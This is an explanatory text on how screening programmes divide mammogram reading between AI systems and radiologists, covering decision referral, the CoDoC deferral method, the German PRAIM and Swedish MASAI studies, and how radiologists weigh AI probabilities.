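A team can protect people's skills by also giving them some easy cases. Suppose the machine is right on 95% of 1,000 easy cases and a person on 90%. Giving the person 50 of them at random would add an average of 2.5 wrong answers. The team could avoid these extra errors by using the machine's answers and treating the person's as practice. The person's answers would also provide an up-to-date record of their accuracy, which a deferral rule needs. None of the experiments described here establishes how much practice is enough.

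A machine may ask for help too often or too rarely. Fügener and colleagues found that a wide range of cut-offs worked well, but their calculation put no limit on people's time. Bondi and colleagues limited it, and estimated that their 1% deferral rate would cut a month's checking from about 302 hours to three. A monthly limit suits photographs, which can wait, but not cars at a junction, where designers also need to know the most requests that could arrive within a few minutes.

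Outsiders can rarely judge whether a company's machines ask for help at the right rate. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask. Within a company, too many requests are easy to notice because they create a queue. When a machine asks too rarely, nobody is looking for the errors it makes, so people need to check a random sample of the cases it handled itself. They should also check extra cases from just above the confidence cut-off, since the machine would hand these over next if it asked more often.

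## Dividing the reading of mammograms by machine confidence

Breast cancer screening already divides its work between two human readers, so a programme can give part of it to a machine without redesigning the whole process. Screening programmes regularly offer mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, to women without symptoms. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan and sometimes a biopsy. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women through this process. For every 1,000 women, the programme recalled 42, took biopsies from 10 and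 found cancer in 6.

Most women recalled after a mammogram are healthy, and a higher recall rate usually means more false alarms. Missed cancers appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due. These are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that 20% to 30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the previous mammogram. A programme can always find more cancers by recalling more women, so a new way of dividing the reading has to do well on both recall rate and interval cancers.

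Machines and radiologists seem to miss different cancers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compares an AI with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 Danish screenings. The researchers set the AI to match the radiologists' average specificity, which is the share of healthy women a reader clears. Of the cancers that screening had found, the AI flagged 1,156 and the radiologists 1,252. Of the interval cancers, which screening had missed, the AI flagged 117 and the radiologists 39. Part of this contrast is built in, because the radiologists' own readings helped determine which group each cancer fell into. But the AI flagged almost as many cancers in total (1,273 compared with 1,291), including 117 that screening had missed.

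### Decision referral

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed a division of work called decision referral. An AI gives each scan a score from 0 to 1 for how malignant it looks, and engineers set two thresholds. The system labels scans below the lower threshold normal and scans above the upper threshold suspicious. It refers the rest to a radiologist without showing the score. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, it would settle scans that score 0.02 or 0.97 and refer one that scores 0.5. "Confident" here means that the score is close to either end of the scale.

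The researchers tested the system on 82,851 scans from two German screening sites that had supplied no training data. Sensitivity in the table is the share of cancers flagged.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI alone did worse overall than a radiologist, but the two together did better than either alone. Among 1,000 healthy women, a radiologist alone would raise about 66 false alarms, and the combination about 57. The AI also correctly labelled 63% of the scans as normal, so no radiologist would have had to read them.

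The combination worked because the AI did better than radiologists on the scans it was confident about. That comparison justifies giving those scans to the machine. The AI's AUROC also rose from 0.95 on all scans to 0.98 on those, but the rise alone is weak evidence, since removing cases with middling scores makes any set of cases easier to separate.

A clinic can choose its thresholds based on what it most wants to improve. With one setting, the AI correctly labelled 73.8% of scans normal and specificity rose to 95.9%, while sensitivity stayed about the same as a radiologist's. With another, the AI correctly labelled 44.5% of scans normal, sensitivity rose to 93.3%, and specificity fell to 91.0%.

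### Learning where clinicians do better

Leibig and colleagues chose their thresholds by checking the combined results on earlier scans. This works less well when there are few cancers to learn from, because many pairs of thresholds then look equally good. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this problem called CoDoC, which can be added to an existing AI without retraining the AI. CoDoC learns when to defer to clinicians from a set of past cases, and needs only the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each.

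For each AI score, CoDoC estimates what the programme would gain or lose if clinicians decided instead of the AI. Suppose the AI calls every scan below 0.5 normal, and the programme values a point of sensitivity as much as a point of specificity. Suppose also that 4% of all cancers and 2% of all healthy scans score around 0.3, and that clinicians catch three quarters of those cancers and wrongly recall a tenth of those healthy women. Deferring these scans to clinicians raises sensitivity by 3 points and lowers specificity by 0.2 points, so clinicians should read them.

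Another 0.2% of cancers and 60% of healthy scans receive scores close to zero. Even if clinicians catch half of these cancers and wrongly recall only 1% of the healthy women, deferring to them raises sensitivity by 0.1 percentage points and lowers specificity by 0.6. The AI should therefore read these scans itself. This decision follows the general deferral rule, with separate weights for missed cancers and false alarms.

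CoDoC fits smooth curves to the past cases so that a few unusual cancers don't determine where deferral begins. Smoothing made almost no difference when there were plenty of past cases, but it helped with an American dataset that had only 26 cancers to learn from.

| Scans | Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Two radiologists, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
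| UK | AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| UK | CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| UK | CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| US | One radiologist | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| US | AI alone | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| US | CoDoC | 96.7% | 90.9% |

The British sensitivities look low compared with those of Leibig and colleagues because they are based on every cancer that appeared within 39 months, including those that screening had missed. Setting CoDoC to reduce false positives cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

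In the American data, CoDoC did better than the radiologist even though the AI alone did far worse. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so a single extra miss would have lowered sensitivity by about three percentage points. The gain in specificity is more reliable because it was measured on thousands of healthy women.

CoDoC can also show that deferral is not worth trying. Dvijotham and colleagues applied it to five commercial AI systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using records from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. Deferral improved specificity by between 1.7 and 5.0 points for three of the systems but did not help the two most accurate. For those two, there was almost nothing to gain even when the researchers gave the method unfair advantages by allowing deferral in up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitting it to the test cases. Radiologists may still have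 been right about some of the cases these two systems got wrong, but those cases could not be identified from the scores.

### What old scans cannot show

These results come from retrospective studies, which reuse scans that doctors have already read. Google DeepMind (2023) describes CoDoC's test conditions as "hypothetical medical settings". The calculations assume that radiologists would read the referred scans exactly as they did when those scans were mixed in with all the others. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident decision the AI made, even when it was wrong.

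Old records are also incomplete, because nobody recalled the women whose scans only the AI flagged. Some apparent false alarms may have been cancers that came to light after the records ended. The German dataset also contained no interval cancers, so the study could not count cases where the AI caught a cancer that both radiologists had missed, or show whether decision referral would reduce interval cancers.

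### Decision referral in German clinics

The PRAIM study, reported by Eisemann and colleagues, tested a version of decision referral in ordinary practice. It ran at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023, with 119 radiologists. The software, from the company Vara, labelled the least suspicious scans "normal" in the reading list, but radiologists still read them. If a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious that the software had rated among the most suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

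Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software, and the AI group consists of women whose scans at least one radiologist read with it. The two groups therefore differed from the start, so the researchers adjusted for which radiologists had read each scan and how the AI had classified it.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
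| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, radiologists with AI found 17.6% more cancers (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalled about the same number of women. Before adjustment, their recall rate was clearly higher, so the claim that they found more cancers without more recalls depends heavily on the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues also ran a placebo test of their method, where no effect was expected, and found a difference of only 0.8%. This is reassuring, but the interval was wide, from −9.9% to 11.6%.

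The safety net gives more direct evidence that the AI caught cancers radiologists had missed. It displayed 2,233 alerts, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them. Those led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. The second radiologist might have caught some of these anyway. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, whereas the 2022 simulation had assumed they would accept every one.

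The "normal" label was also mostly right. The AI gave it to 262,055 scans across both groups, and radiologists found cancer in only 45 of them. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women whose scans had this label and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 recalls. If the programme had accepted the label without a human reading, it would have missed those 20 cancers but cut the reading by more than half. The researchers estimate that it would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the group without AI, with 15% fewer recalls.

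Radiologists found cancer in 0.13 per 1,000 scans labelled normal in the AI group, compared with 0.23 in the other group, where they could not see the label. Seeing the label may have led them to look less carefully. In the AI group, the median reading took 16 seconds for a scan labelled normal and 30 seconds for one with no label. But radiologists may also have tended to use the software for easier scans, and the counts are small, so the difference is only a reason to investigate.

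Finding more cancers at screening is also not always a benefit. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never would. After adjustment, radiologists with AI found 1.4 such cases per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

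### The Swedish trial

Counting interval cancers is a better test of whether extra detection prevents harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this count in the full results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate risk scores and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

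| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. An interim analysis had found that AI reduced the reading workload by 44%, so a programme short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the system even if it does not reduce interval cancers. But ecancer overstates the result in reporting that AI reduces them by 12%.

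The share of cancers found at screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Leaving chance aside, most of the extra cancers probably would not have appeared within two years. Finding such cancers early raises the share even if it prevents no interval cancers. If the AI group had found 65 extra cancers of this kind and still had 93 interval cancers, its share would have been 77.9%. Early detection may still help women with such cancers, and it is encouraging that the share rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ.

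### Cancer risk and self-confidence

The Swedish trial sorted scans by their risk of cancer rather than by the AI's confidence in its own answer. The table compares the two approaches for three invented scans, assuming the AI's estimates are calibrated.

| Estimated risk of cancer | AI's confidence in its answer | Decision referral | Swedish trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | High | AI labels it normal | One radiologist |
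| 50% | Low | Radiologist decides without the score | Two radiologists |
| 99% | High | AI flags it as suspicious | Two radiologists |

Decision referral directs human attention to scans the AI is unsure about. The Swedish trial directed it to scans likely to show cancer, even if the AI was almost certain of its answer. That is sensible, because an error on such a scan would probably mean a missed cancer. But the trial's good results do not show that the AI's confidence identifies the scans it gets wrong and radiologists get right. Radiologists also saw the AI's marks, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the marks from the effect of sorting the scans.

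The two approaches give largely the same result for low-risk scans, which make up most of the work. A calibrated AI that puts the risk at 0.1% is also 99.9% confident that the woman is healthy. The trial therefore gives some indirect support for using machines to reduce human reading of such scans, although a radiologist still read every one.

A low risk score does not guarantee a correct result. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI scored mammograms from 1 to 10. Of 305 interval cancers, 122 had received the highest score and 23 the lowest. If a programme had cleared women based on the lowest score, the score would not have distinguished those 23 from healthy women. Some of the cancers may not have been visible at screening, and a radiologist would not have found those either.

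A separate measure of uncertainty might catch some errors that a risk score misses. Two scans could get the same 2% risk, one because the image is clear and the other because it is unlike anything in the training data. Verboom and colleagues used Dutch screening data to test a system that reports both risk and certainty. According to The ASCO Post, the AI's decision stood only when the AI was certain, and two radiologists read the other scans. MedImaging reports 6.6 cancers found and 23.7 women recalled per 1,000, both comparable to ordinary double reading, with radiologists reading only about 62% of the scans.

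However, that system's certainty still depended on risk. According to Healthcare in Europe, one version measured uncertainty by the entropy of the estimated probability of cancer in the most suspicious region. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. If the AI wrongly gave a region a 1% probability of cancer, that result would therefore count as certain, as it would under decision referral.

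### When doctors see the machine's probabilities

A hospital could show radiologists the AI's probability for every scan and let them combine it with their own judgment, instead of deciding who reads each scan. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this in an experiment first published in 2023 (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experiment used chest X-rays, so the results may not carry over exactly to mammograms. The 227 radiologists judged cases with and without the AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers scored their answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

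The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its probabilities, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but became no more accurate on average. Seeing the probabilities improved their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and made them worse when it was uncertain. Clinical history did improve their estimates on average, so radiologists could use information that the AI did not have.

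Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combine evidence:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × AI's evidence + d × radiologist's own log-odds.

An ideal user would have b = d = 1 and count only what the AI adds to their own knowledge. The radiologists' estimated values were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so they gave the AI far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI provides independent evidence that multiplies the odds by four. The correct estimate is then 50%, but a radiologist with these weights would estimate about 30%.

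The harm came from a broader form of correlation neglect, in which radiologists treated the AI's reading of the same X-ray as independent evidence. Underweighting good advice would only have reduced its benefit. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 40% chance of disease, and the AI then gives 30%. If the disease is usually much rarer than that, 30% looks like further evidence for it, and the radiologist raises the estimate. But if the AI usually gives 45% for shadows that worry radiologists this much, its 30% is a reason to lower the estimate. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although an ideal user would have lowered them.

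The researchers then calculated the best way to assign cases according to the AI's probability. Their main example was one lung condition, and they counted a radiologist's time as $10. If missing the condition costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, usually without seeing the AI's probability. Assigning each case to either the AI or the radiologist generally worked better than giving it to both. Like the retrospective results, these findings were calculated and not tested in practice.

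These findings fit decision referral, which hides the AI's score on uncertain scans, where seeing it did harm. In the German study, radiologists also made their own judgment before a safety-net alert appeared. Experiments on human-machine pairs have likewise found that, on average, the pair does worse than its better member working alone.

Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) follows up on the radiologist data. As Agarwal and colleagues summarise it, radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would gain.

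People also respond differently to a system as they gain experience with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags possible blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of its flags, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or started checking it less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too crude a measure to show which happened. To find out, a hospital would have to check whether its radiologists still reject the AI's false alarms as often as they did at the start.
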